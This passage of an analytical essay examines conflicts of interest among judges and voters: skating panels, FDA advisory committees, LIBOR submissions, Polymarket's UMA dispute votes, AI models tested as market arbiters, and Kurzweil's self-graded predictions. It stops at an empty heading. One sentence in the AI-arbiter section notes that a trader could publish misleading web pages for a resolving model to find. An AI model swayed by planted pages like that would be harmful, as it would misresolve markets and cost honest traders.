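The union also began dropping the scores of three of the twelve judges at random. This doesn't remove bias, because a biased judge is as likely to stay in as anyone else. As Zitzewitz points out, an average of nine scores out of twelve is the average of all twelve plus random noise. When the Yale statistician Jay Emerson noticed that the random draw had changed who won a medal, the union apparently responded by scrambling the order of the scores on its score sheets.

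Hiding skating judges' names from the public didn't blind the judges, just as anonymity doesn't blind a forecasting panel. Each judge still knew which skater she was scoring, the skater's country and which federation would decide whether she judged again. Because a judge can't avoid seeing the skater, the practical remedies are to keep her off panels that score her compatriots or to change who appoints her.

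The union voted to return to named scores before the 2016–17 season, according to *home country preference analysis* (2018), which uses the newly public data to measure each judge's preference for her own country. But skating officials told BuzzFeed News' *The Edge* that national federations still chose their own judges, and Tim Gerber, a former US skater, said that a federation would replace a judge whose scores it disliked.

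### Whether dropping extreme scores makes judges more honest

Skating and ski jumping also drop the highest and lowest scores before averaging. This limits one judge's influence, but Zitzewitz warned in The Christian Science Monitor that it "may come at a real cost". An extreme score may come from the one judge who noticed a mistake. A judge whose lone high score won't count also has more reason to look for allies.

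Judges might still behave better under such a rule, because a dropped score draws attention to them. A change in freeski halfpipe, in which skiers perform tricks in a large channel of snow, provides a test. Until the 2018/19 season, the panel's score was the plain average of five judges' scores from 0 to 100. From then on, panels usually had six judges, and the public official results showed the highest and lowest scores crossed out.

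Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, analyzed 29,383 scores for 5,305 runs. They compared each judge with the others scoring the same run and adjusted for how strict each judge was that season. Before the change, judges gave compatriots 0.365 points more than the other judges did. After it, the gap was 0.125 points, which they couldn't distinguish from zero.

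The fall from 0.365 to 0.125 was not itself statistically significant. In men's finals, favoritism dropped from 0.64 to 0.11 points, but in women's finals it fell only from 0.48 to 0.47. Around the same time, the sport also introduced an automatic alert for large gaps between judges' scores, which could have discouraged favoritism too.

With five judges, an unbiased compatriot should give the highest score 20% of the time, but the actual rate was about 28% for both men and women. With six judges, the expected rate was 16.7%, and the actual rates were 19.4% for men and 21.2% for women. So the rule probably helped somewhat, but some favoritism seems to have survived in the women's competitions.

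### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether to approve a drug. The votes are only advice, but *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, found that the agency followed them in most cases. Some members have consulted for the company seeking approval (the sponsor), own its shares or give paid talks for it.

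Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared members who had financial ties with members who had none, using statistical models to account for other differences. The last column of the table converts her odds ratios into percentages, assuming that a member with no ties would vote for the sponsor 60% of the time.

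| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio for a pro-sponsor vote | p-value | Chance of a pro-sponsor vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | .48 | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | .03 | 69% |
| Advisory board, sponsor only | 4.97 | .005 | 88% |

FDA advisory committee members with ties only to the sponsor were more likely to vote in its favor, and those on the sponsor's advisory boards were much more likely to do so. Members who also had ties to competitors showed no clear bias, perhaps because they had interests on both sides. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016) adds that owning a stake only in the sponsor, or speaking only for it, was also associated with more favorable votes.

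The odds ratios for exclusive and mixed ties, 1.49 and 1.16, aren't far apart, and a rough calculation from their p-values suggests that the difference could easily be due to chance. The advisory board result is much stronger, but Pham-Kanter examined several kinds of tie, which makes it more likely that one would stand out by chance.

These biases would seldom have changed a committee's decision. At the median meeting, about 13% of members had a conflict, or two on a committee of fifteen. Even if both had ties only to the sponsor, and each was therefore 69% rather than 60% likely to vote favorably, they would add an average of about 0.2 favorable votes per question. An earlier study of 221 meetings, by Peter Lurie and colleagues at the consumer group Public Citizen, found only a "weak relationship" between conflicts and votes, as Pink Sheet reported. The study concluded that excluding the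 conflicted members wouldn't have changed the outcomes, but that calculation leaves out any influence those members had on how others voted.

### Experts who already liked the company

Drug companies, like lawyers who hire forensic experts, may choose people who already agree with them. An expert who believed in a company's drugs before she joined its advisory board would favor the sponsor even if the money didn't influence her, and Pham-Kanter's data can't rule this out.

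Financial ties may also reflect expertise. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) notes this and sets out a model meant to separate members' skill from their bias. Companies want advice from people who know the field, and those people may vote differently because they understand the evidence better. The weak effect of mixed ties fits this explanation as well as it fits the idea that competing interests cancel out, because rival firms that hire the same expert probably want her for her knowledge rather than her enthusiasm for one of them.

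Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that approval votes became more common after a law effectively excluded members with conflicts, and that members' average expertise fell sharply. If money had been pushing committees towards approval, approval votes should have become less common. They also found a weak positive link between conflicts and approval votes under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but a significant negative link under a broader one. Members' characteristics, such as expertise, predicted their votes better than conflicts did.

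That counts against a large, general effect of money. But it compares results before and after the law changed, and companies may have brought better drugs to the committees after the change. It also does not refute the result for advisory boards, because a broad measure of conflicts mixes close ties with trivial ones.

In an earlier paper, the two researchers used the stock market as a benchmark from outside the committees. Investors see nearly the same evidence as committee members, so a biased approval ought to surprise them. Gaffney (2015) reports in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* that most committees had conflicted members, but that these committees produced only 42% of the surprising approvals. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because an investor who knows that a committee includes the sponsor's friends can expect a favorable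 vote and won't be surprised by it.

The same paper found that committees whose conflicts favored the drug recommended approval 80% of the time, compared with 69% for committees without conflicts. But the FDA later approved 90% of the drugs in the first group and 71% in the second. Either the drugs in the first group were better, or the committees' advice influenced the agency. Gaffney notes that the researchers didn't check whether the committees and the agency agreed about each drug.

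Excluding conflicted members therefore removes expertise, and an organizer should weigh that loss against the size of the tie. A sensible rule might bar members of the sponsor's own advisory boards but let an expert with small, varied ties give evidence without voting. The organizer also has to know about the ties to apply such a rule. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) found that 38% of 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022 included a patient or consumer representative who was active in an advocacy group with pharmaceutical funding. At about 11% of meetings, the sponsor itself funded the group. The representatives often hadn't disclosed these ties at the meeting. Kanter and Mankowitz didn't test whether the ties affected votes.

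### How a discarded estimate could move LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was for decades the main benchmark for the interest banks charge each other, and mortgages, business loans and trades worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on it. Each working day, each bank on a panel estimated the rate at which it could borrow from other banks. For years, the US dollar panel had 16 members. The administrator discarded the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the other eight.

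The banks also held contracts that gained or lost value when LIBOR moved, so they were judges with a stake in the outcome. Some of their traders asked the employees who submitted the estimates to raise or lower them.

A false estimate can change the average even when the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates are discarded. If it is high enough, it will be discarded, but it can still push another bank's estimate into the average. Suppose the 16 honest estimates run from 3.01% to 3.16% in steps of 0.01 percentage points. One bank then submits 3.20% instead of its honest 3.05%, and a second submits 3.20% instead of 3.06%.

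| Estimates | Discarded as low | Averaged | Discarded as high | LIBOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 3.01 to 3.04 | 3.05 to 3.12 | 3.13 to 3.16 | 3.085% |
| One bank says 3.20 | 3.01 to 3.04 | 3.06 to 3.13 | 3.14 to 3.16, 3.20 | 3.095% |
| Two banks say 3.20 | 3.01 to 3.04 | 3.07 to 3.14 | 3.15, 3.16, 3.20, 3.20 | 3.105% |

The administrator excludes the first bank's 3.20% from the average. But the middle group now includes the 3.13% that the administrator would otherwise have discarded, in place of the bank's honest 3.05%. The average therefore rises by (3.13 − 3.05)/8, or 0.01 percentage points, which is worth about $250,000 on $10 billion of three-month contracts.

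If LIBOR had been a plain average of all 16 estimates, the same false estimate would have raised it by slightly less, about 0.009 points (0.15/16). Trimming helps only against larger exaggerations. An estimate of 4.00% would raise the plain average by about 0.06 points and the trimmed one by 0.01, but the bank can get the same 0.01 with an estimate of just 3.13%.

Krumer and colleagues cite a study by Eisl and colleagues, who calculated that LIBOR would have been easier to manipulate without trimming. Those calculations used estimates that banks submitted under the trimmed rule, but banks might have submitted different estimates without trimming.

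A bank's interest could also change from day to day. It might want a high rate on Monday, when one contract came due, and a low rate on Thursday, when another did. Its estimates could then be right on average over a year but wrong on the days its contracts came due. The method used to detect bias in skating judges, which looks for a consistent lean in one direction, would miss this unless the researcher also knew which contracts the bank held.

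Publishing the estimates with the banks' names gave the banks another stake in what they submitted. During the financial crisis, a bank that submitted a high estimate was in effect admitting that other banks considered it a risky borrower, so some banks submitted low estimates to look healthier. Administrators later delayed publication of the individual estimates by three months. Naming judges worked better in skating because a skating score doesn't reflect on the judge's finances.

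### Settlements and the traders' convictions

Barclays agreed to pay British and American authorities about $450 million in 2012 over its conduct on LIBOR and Euribor, a similar rate for the euro. UBS agreed to pay about $1.5 billion later that year, and Deutsche Bank $2.5 billion in 2015.

Courts also convicted individual traders. Tom Hayes, who had worked for UBS and Citigroup, went to prison over LIBOR, and Carlo Palombo of Barclays over Euribor. In July 2025, the UK Supreme Court quashed both convictions. The trial judges had in effect told the juries that an estimate influenced by a bank's trading interests could not be genuine. The Supreme Court ruled that the juries should have decided whether an estimate was genuine, because that was a question of fact. It didn't declare the men innocent, and it said that a properly instructed jury could have convicted Hayes on the evidence.

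The ruling shows how hard it is to punish a judge for using her discretion. If a bank could borrow at anything from 3.05% to 3.08%, depending on which lender it called, then 3.08% is a defensible answer even if the person who chose it was thinking of the bank's trades. Prosecutors have to prove what that person believed, but an organizer who wants a reliable score only has to keep the stake from affecting the choice.

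### Replacing estimates with transactions

Regulators eventually replaced LIBOR with rates calculated from real transactions. Most versions of LIBOR ended in 2021, and the main dollar versions ended in June 2023. SOFR, the dollar replacement, is the median rate on overnight loans backed by US government bonds, weighted by loan size. SONIA, the sterling replacement, still drops the highest and lowest quarters of the rates, but these are rates on real loans, weighted by volume, instead of banks' opinions.

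A bank can still try to move a rate based on actual transactions, but it has to lend or borrow real money at a bad price, and the market is too large for a few trades to matter much. Under LIBOR, a bank could submit a false estimate at no cost unless someone caught it.

The replacements don't measure quite the same thing as LIBOR. LIBOR covered unsecured loans of up to a year, so it included the risk that a bank might fail. SOFR covers overnight loans secured by government bonds. When people converted old three-month dollar contracts to SOFR, they typically added a fixed 0.26 percentage points to make up for the difference. Banks had almost stopped making the kind of loans LIBOR covered to each other, so regulators had to choose a different rate that they could measure from the available transactions.

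Some sports limit what judges score. In ski jumping, officials measure the distance and judges score only the style. In a 2006 study, Zitzewitz found that bias was larger where scoring was more subjective, as in ice dancing.

The forecasting company could have done the same with its competitor's three cities. It could have asked whether a public register listed a licensed location in each city by the end of December, instead of asking a panel whether the competitor had "opened". Customers want to know something slightly different, since a licensed shop may still be closed. The company would also have to name the register when it made the forecast, so that its employees couldn't later pick whichever source supported a yes.

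## Prediction markets settled by voters who hold bets

Many questions that people bet on can't be settled by checking a source such as a public register. In 2025, Polymarket users traded more than $200 million on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes how traders then argued over whether the dark jacket, shirt and trousers he wore to a NATO summit were a suit.

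Polymarket settles disputed bets by a vote among owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who may vote even if they have bet on the outcome. A skating judge can favor a compatriot, but a UMA voter can also buy a financial stake in the result while the vote is still open.

### How a disputed question reaches a vote

Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750, according to Polymarket's documentation. Others then have two hours to challenge it. If nobody does, the market pays out on the proposed answer, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. If someone challenges it, a second proposal is made. If that is challenged too, the question goes to UMA's token holders.

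The documentation says that anyone may propose an answer, but The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* describes a change that restricts proposals to approved parties. The change didn't restrict voting. Under *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025), the formal proposal for the change, disputes still go to people who have staked UMA tokens, or locked them up in order to vote.

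Only about 0.2% of Polymarket's markets reach a vote. But there are so many markets that UMA held 354 votes on them in March 2026 alone, according to Devor's (2026) Barron's article, *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*.

Each staked token counts as one vote. Voters commit to an answer in secret and reveal it later. UMA's *DVM 2.0*, the system's technical documentation, says that a ruling needs votes from at least 5 million tokens and agreement from 65% of all staked tokens. If a vote falls short, it moves to the next round, and after several failed rounds the voters can drop the question.

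UMA's voters debate each case on the chat service Discord and can announce their votes there, although UMA says the secret phase keeps voters from influencing each other. In March 2026, they had to decide whether President Trump had talked to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that month. A voter with roughly 10% of the votes announced a yes vote, and the market's odds of a yes rose to 96.5%, although Devor found no new information in the news that could explain the rise.

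### A penalty for voting with the minority

UMA defines the correct vote as whatever the majority decides, so it calls votes for the losing side incorrect. A voter who votes incorrectly or misses the vote loses 0.1% of her staked tokens, and the voters on the winning side share those tokens.

Suppose a voter has staked tokens worth $50,000 and loses $50 if she votes with the minority. She has read the rules and is 90% sure that the right answer is no, but she thinks there's a 70% chance that the majority will vote yes. Voting no would cost her $35 on average, and voting yes would cost her $15. Her confidence in the right answer affects this calculation only if it changes how she expects others to vote.

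The system relies on a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. If everyone expects everyone else to read the rules and vote honestly, the truth is a natural Schelling point. Reciprocal scoring relies on the same logic and has the same weakness, which is that people can settle on an answer other than the truth. With UMA, that could be the answer a large token holder is known to prefer. Polymarket Guide's *Accusations from the "Yes" Side* notes that voters may side with the largest holders against their own judgment.

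The vote on Trump and Xi shows how fast expectations can change. Trump told reporters he had spoken to Xi, but Chinese state media never confirmed a call in March. At the end of the month, Polymarket declared there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two had talked. Dozens of voters then switched their votes, and the market resolved to "No". Polymarket's reasoning may have persuaded them, or they may have realized which side was going to win.

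### When a bet is worth more than the penalty

Suppose a voter thinks the right answer is no but holds a bet that pays G dollars if the ruling is yes. Her vote for yes raises the chance of that ruling by d. Her staked tokens are worth s, and the chance that she ends up in the minority is m. If a wrong ruling would damage confidence in UMA, her tokens would also lose D dollars in value. Leaving aside the penalty she might pay for an honest vote, voting for her bet pays on average when

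d(G − D) > 0.001ms.

At Devor's May 2026 price of 51 cents, 100,000 tokens are worth $51,000, and the penalty is at most $51. Suppose the voter's bet pays $20,000 and a wrong ruling would cut the token's price by 10%, costing her $5,100. She would still gain $14,900 if the ruling went her way. Even if she is almost certain to lose the vote, voting yes is profitable on average if it raises the chance of a yes ruling by about a third of a percentage point.

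Voters who succeed in manipulating a result face no penalty. They are in the majority, so they collect tokens from the honest minority. The only deterrent for a group large enough to win is that the token's price might fall, which matters most to people with many tokens and small bets. The token had already lost 98% of its value since its peak in 2021.

A voter can also bet after the event. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that once the true outcome is clear, shares in the wrong answer trade for almost nothing. At 2 cents each, $10,000 buys 500,000 shares, which pay $500,000 if the vote settles on that answer.

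### What 25% of the votes can do

To reach a 65% threshold, a voter who holds 25% of the staked tokens needs another 40 percentage points, or about 53% of the tokens held by others. If the others' tokens split evenly, his side gets 62.5%, just short of the threshold. If 90% of their tokens go against him, his side gets only 32.5% and loses.

He therefore can't easily force through an absurd answer with his own votes, but he can often decide a close question. He can also delay a clear one if allies with just over 10% of the tokens help him keep the other side below 65%. Abstentions make it harder for him to win because the threshold counts every staked token. If holders of a tenth of the staked tokens abstain, he needs about 62% of the votes that other people cast.

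In March 2025, Polymarket had a contract, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Liu and colleagues report that someone proposed resolving it as "yes" although the two countries had reached no such agreement, and that it still resolved to "yes" after someone else challenged the proposal. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026), a single actor used 25% of the voting power. The threshold, which UMA has since raised, was then 50%, so that actor needed only a third of the remaining tokens to reach it.

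*Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* identifies an account called BornTooLate.eth, which held about 1.3 million tokens. That seems too few to account for a quarter of the votes. In *UMA Emissions Reduction #3*, forum contributor Lee | RL gives figures for 2026 that imply about 19.8 million staked tokens, a quarter of which would be about 5 million. If the total was similar in 2025, the actor probably had other accounts.

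The Ukraine case is good evidence that the vote can produce the wrong result even when the facts are public. It is weaker evidence that voters voted for profit, because nobody involved seems to have made much money, and a large holder who sincerely misread the rules would have voted the same way.

### How many voters have bets

A Wall Street Journal analysis of a year of Polymarket and blockchain data, published in May 2026, linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, or nearly one in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the question. The ten largest wallets held more than half the votes in most disputes.

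Devor randomly sampled 50 markets that UMA votes had resolved over four months. In 36 of them, or 72%, at least one voter had a live bet on the question, and in every case the vote matched the bet.

The gap between nearly one in five and 72% is too wide to be chance, since a random sample of 50 has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Neither newspaper explains it. They covered different periods, and the monthly number of votes more than tripled in the year to March 2026. The Journal may also have included challenges that never reached a vote, or used a stricter test for linking a voter's wallet to a bet, either of which would lower its share. Both newspapers may have missed some bets, because a voter can bet from a separate wallet that nobody connects to her.

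UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that the conflicted votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". James Fry, a spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA, told the Journal that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. Polymarket replied that voters lose tokens if they vote incorrectly, so they have a strong reason not to vote against a verifiable outcome.

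Polymarket's argument is weak because the penalty is small and depends on the majority rather than the facts. Lambur's is better, because if an answer would still have won without the conflicted votes, those votes didn't decide it. But, as with the FDA committees, this leaves out any influence the conflicted voters had on other voters, and UMA's penalty gives voters an extra reason to follow each other.

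### Why matching votes don't prove bias

Every vote matched the voter's bet, but honest voters could produce the same result by betting on what they already believe. Someone who reads the rules and concludes that the answer is no will buy No shares and vote no. Because trading continues during the vote, others may buy shares after deciding how to vote, or after seeing which side is likely to win.

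Moore and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning people to sides. For Polymarket, the best substitute is probably to check blockchain data for when each voter bought shares. Someone who bought weeks before the dispute began can't have chosen a side by studying it. If such voters almost always support their bets while voters without bets are divided, the bets are probably influencing the votes. An early buyer may still have read the rules in an unusual way from the start, but this test would be more informative than only checking whether votes match bets.

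### Whether a bet buys better research

One UMA voter, known on Discord as "Scout", told the Journal that people with bets make better judges. He said voters without a bet spend "five minutes max" on a dispute, and that the alternative to traders with a conflict is "morons with no conflict of interest". Scout sat on the voting committee of UMA.rocks, a startup that lets token holders pool their votes and accounted for 8% of the votes in recent disputes. He said he routinely bet on disputed contracts while voting on them. UMA.rocks fired him in late April over allegations of earlier market manipulation, which he denies.

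Voters have little financial reason to research hard questions. A voter with $5,000 in tokens loses only $5 if she votes with the minority, which is unlikely to make her spend an hour studying the terms of a cease-fire in Lebanon. The penalty is the same for easy and hard questions. One person who replied to Lee | RL's post called voting "time consuming and costly". Copying the apparent majority takes less time and is no more likely to incur the penalty.

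Betting doesn't necessarily encourage traders to look for the correct answer. A trader who already holds Yes shares profits if the vote is yes, whether or not that's correct, so he has a reason to look for arguments in favor of yes. A trader who hasn't bet yet profits by predicting the vote, and the result may not match the correct answer.

UMA could let bettors present evidence but not vote, which would keep the benefit of their research. It could pay other voters for their time, much as the Gujarat reform paid its auditors.

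### Recusal among anonymous voters

A rule against voting on a question one has bet on would be hard to enforce, because most UMA voters are anonymous and could bet from another wallet or have a friend bet for them. The voters whom the Journal linked to Polymarket accounts were not breaking a rule, and a ban would give them a reason to hide their bets. It might even make things worse, because honest bettors would stop voting, leaving dishonest ones with a larger share of the votes.

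UMA would also have to change its rules to make recusal work. The 65% threshold counts all staked tokens, so UMA would have to exclude the tokens of voters who recuse themselves and stop fining them for missing the vote. A ban seems more practical for a pool like UMA.rocks, which can ask its committee members to identify themselves and disclose their bets.

### Letting the operator decide

Kalshi resolves its own markets. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, describes an internal team that checks outcomes against sources named in advance, and an Outcome Review Committee for ambiguous cases. The company knows who its judges are and can forbid them to bet, but it has its own stake in the outcome, since it may want to avoid refunds, lawsuits or angering a group of large customers.

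Designers of these markets have had to choose between voters and a trusted arbiter from the start. *SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025) traces the choice to two designs from 2014, one using a vote and the other arbiters. Polymarket has used both. Its own staff resolved disputes until early 2022, when it reached a settlement with the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The Journal reports that handing disputes to token holders strengthened Polymarket's argument that it was an offshore platform outside US regulation. According to Polymarket Guide, Polymarket's own team resolves markets on its newer US platform.

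Polymarket also has considerable power over the votes on its international platform, because it can clarify a contract's rules during a dispute. It used this power in a dispute over whether Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy), a company with large bitcoin holdings, would sell any bitcoin by May 31, 2026. According to Crypto Valley Journal, Strategy sold 32 bitcoins for about $2.5 million between May 26 and 31 but didn't disclose the sale until June 1. Polymarket said in a bulletin that no company statement, blockchain data or consensus of credible reporting had confirmed a sale within the contract's timeframe.

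UMA's voters upheld the "No" outcome in Polymarket's market on a Strategy bitcoin sale. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* quotes a trader called willo2, who claimed to have lost $500,000. He argued that UMA has to follow the rules as Polymarket writes them, so the voters were "forced to ratify" the result even if they found it ridiculous. Reports of the money involved range from more than $60 million in trading (Crypto Valley Journal) to $85 million (The Defiant, *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale*, 2026) and $175.2 million (Cross, *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*).

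If willo2 is right, Polymarket's decision determined the outcome, so removing every voter with a bet wouldn't have changed it. An independent panel would have faced the same problem if the company could rewrite the question after the event.

Polymarket has occasionally rejected a vote. In June 2024, nearly all UMA votes went against the claim that Donald Trump's son Barron had probably been involved in a cryptocurrency called DJT. CoinDesk's *Polymarket Contradicts Its Oracle Service in Rarity for Prediction Market* (2024) reports that Polymarket said UMA was wrong and promised a fix. Devor, apparently describing the same case, says that Polymarket refunded traders.

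### AI models as arbiters

Wen and colleagues asked five AI models, which hold no bets, to search the web and rule on 259 disputed Polymarket markets that had since been resolved. Each model answered three times, and the researchers used its majority answer. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, matched the final result in 89.58% of the markets, and the worst matched it in 71.43%.

Those figures measure agreement with the result, not accuracy, so a model that repeated the mistake about Ukraine's minerals would have counted as correct. Many disputes are also easy. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges they studied arose because someone had proposed an answer before the specified time. Wen and colleagues needed only one dispute to include a market, so some of the 259 probably settled on the second proposal without a vote. The results therefore provide little evidence about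 the hard cases, where a biased judge has the most discretion.

Kota tested three models on 1,189 ordinary Kalshi questions and treated Kalshi's own rulings as the right answers. When the models worked separately and Kota combined their answers, giving more weight to confident ones, the combined answer was right 83.43% of the time, compared with 82.42% for the best single model. The gain was small because the models tended to make the same mistakes. When the models debated first, accuracy fell to about 76%, below that of any model alone, because models that had been right switched to the wrong answers of more confident ones. None of the models had a stake in the outcome, so the harm from debating first doesn't depend on having one.

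Kota's more useful result is that the models could identify easy questions. All three agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.87% of those. A platform could let models settle such questions and send the others to people. Newer models may well do better, but someone still has to choose the model and write its instructions, and that person may have a bet on the outcome. A trader could also publish misleading web pages for the model to find.

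### A second tier that can take away the stake

Liu and colleagues would keep the vote but add a reviewer to whom traders can appeal afterwards. Voters commit tokens to a particular market, and the tokens stay locked after the vote. Anyone who thinks the result is wrong can post a bond and appeal. The review doesn't reverse the payout, but if the reviewer finds that a vote was objectively incorrect, the voter loses the tokens behind it, which go towards compensating the traders who were harmed.

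Their central condition is that controlling the vote must require a stake at least as large as the possible gain from a false result. If π is the most that anyone could gain and α is the share of the votes needed to control the result, voters must together commit at least π/α. For example, if a false ruling could earn someone $650,000 and controlling the result takes 65% of the votes, voters must together commit at least $1 million. Anyone who controls the vote then has at least $650,000 to lose, compared with nothing under UMA's present rules. Voters can commit the same tokens to several markets, but the system must then check that the tokens cover the possible gains from all of them.

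UMA may be too small for this to protect the biggest markets. At 51 cents each, 19.8 million staked tokens are worth about $10 million, and 65% of that is about $6.6 million. If a false ruling could earn someone more than that, even the whole stake wouldn't satisfy the condition. Liu and colleagues suggest sending such a market directly to the reviewer.

The system would also pay voters for their work. In a simulation based on past Polymarket and UMA data, 99% of the markets that met the condition needed no more than about $120 each in rewards under the baseline assumptions, and less than $500 if checking the facts was expensive. This reasonably answers Scout's complaint about lazy voters. But the model assumes that every participant does the research and learns the right answer, whereas a real voter could copy someone else and still collect the reward.

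The proof that manipulation is unprofitable also assumes that someone appeals every manipulated result and that the reviewer always decides correctly. A reviewer who held a bet, or whom a large trader had chosen, would bring back the original conflict of interest. Each question must also have a clear right answer. The Ukraine question had one, but a reviewer could hardly call a vote on whether Zelensky wore a suit objectively incorrect.

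### Polymarket's new system

On October 5, 2026, Polymarket announced that it had begun testing a new set of contracts called Protocol V2. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) reports that the company tentatively plans to use V2 for new markets from November 2. V2 can take answers from UMA, the data service Chainlink and other sources.

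An automatic price feed can settle whether bitcoin reached a certain price without anyone who holds a bet judging the outcome, but it can't settle what counts as a suit. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), a July security review of the software that connects V2 to UMA, describes a system in which disputed questions can still go to a vote of token holders. It also mentions that a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can resolve a market when UMA's process gets stuck.

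## Forecasters who grade their own forecasts

Polymarket traders can take a dispute to a vote, but nobody has to rule on a forecast in a book or blog post, and the person who grades it is often the one who made it. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, graded the predictions for 2009 that he had made in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Other people later graded predictions from the same book, so readers can compare his count with theirs.

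In January 2010, the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of the predictions that seemed wrong. Kurzweil replied that 102 of the book's 108 predictions were correct or essentially correct. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), he counted 89 as entirely correct, 13 as essentially correct, 3 as partially correct, 2 as about ten years off and 1 as wrong. By "essentially correct" he meant that they would come true within a few years, so those 13 had missed the deadline.

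A later count, which the blogger Dan Luu quotes, found 127 successes among 147 predictions, including 12 that were off by a year or two. Counting the late predictions as failures lowers the success rate from 86% to 78% in this count and from 94% to 82% in the earlier one.

Kurzweil had a large stake in his record. He earned large speaking fees, wrote best-selling books and had co-founded Singularity University, which charged $15,000 for a nine-day course on fast-moving technologies. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports that he commissioned investigations to get these scores. It treats a commissioned assessment as a self-assessment unless there is strong reason to think the assessor was independent. That seems fair, given what happened when Gujarat's factories hired their own auditors.

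### Ambiguous words and generous readings

Three of the predictions that Kurzweil defended against Anissimov depended on how common something had to be.

Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common in 2009. He later wrote that "many if not most" semiconductors were already three-dimensional, because manufacturers stacked them vertically. But IEEE Spectrum cites a 2008 market survey that projected such chips would make up only about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest even by 2015.

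Kurzweil also predicted that displays built into eyeglasses would project images into people's eyes. A few such systems existed, and he pointed out that he had never said they would be common. But Luu notes that pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999, so on that reading Kurzweil had hardly made a prediction.

The third was that people who spoke different languages would commonly use translation software to talk by phone. This time the word "commonly" was in the text, and Kurzweil pointed to smartphone apps that had appeared at the end of 2009. He admitted that one could quibble about how common their use was.

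So he read the eyeglass prediction literally and the phone prediction loosely, and each reading turned a doubtful case into a success. Either approach is defensible if a grader sticks to it. A grader who read both predictions literally would have to mark the phone prediction wrong, while one who asked what people in 1999 would have expected would probably mark the eyeglass prediction wrong.

Kurzweil may well have believed all of these verdicts, as Moore and colleagues' agents seemed to believe their valuations. An author also remembers what he meant by a sentence, and nobody else can check that memory.

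### Nine volunteers and 172 statements

Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, began by grading ten randomly chosen predictions himself. He judged five more or less true, four more or less false and one impossible to classify. He then split the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers on the forum Less Wrong and on Reddit's futurology page. Eighteen people signed up, and nine of them graded statements.

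Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order and worked down the list for as long as they liked. This kept people from choosing predictions they already had opinions about, and kept those who stopped early from all grading the same statements. Volunteers rated each statement true, weakly true, weakly false or false, or said they couldn't decide.

According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong told the volunteers to work out what words such as "many" and "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999, and not to call an ambiguous statement true just to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt. Other instructions helped Kurzweil by giving his predictions two extra years, until 2011, to come true and by letting even obvious predictions count as true.

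The nine volunteers gave 531 verdicts. Of these, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false", and in the other 11% the volunteer couldn't decide. One volunteer, Olivia Schaefer, graded all 172 statements and so gave almost a third of the verdicts, but averaging the volunteers' individual percentages changed the results by only about one percentage point.

A second group worked through Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for good deeds. They chose which statements to grade, and second opinions went in a separate column, so the second grader could probably see the first verdict. This group was harsher, with 30% of verdicts true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

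| Grader | Material | Counted as true |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 108 predictions | 94% |
| Kurzweil, second count | 147 predictions | 86% |
| Armstrong | 10 predictions | 50% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 statements, 531 verdicts | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 statements, 204 verdicts | 30% |
| Luu | 59 predictions | 7% |

The last row is the least comparable. Luu graded a Wikipedia list that Peter Diamandis, Kurzweil's co-founder at Singularity University, had cited in support of the 86% figure. The list covered predictions from several books, with target dates from 1985 onwards, including many for 2019. Luu found 4 of 59 correct, or 7 of 62 if he included some arguable ones. He also graded strictly, failing Kurzweil's prediction of personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books because only the book-sized ones existed.

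### How much of the gap comes from Kurzweil's stake

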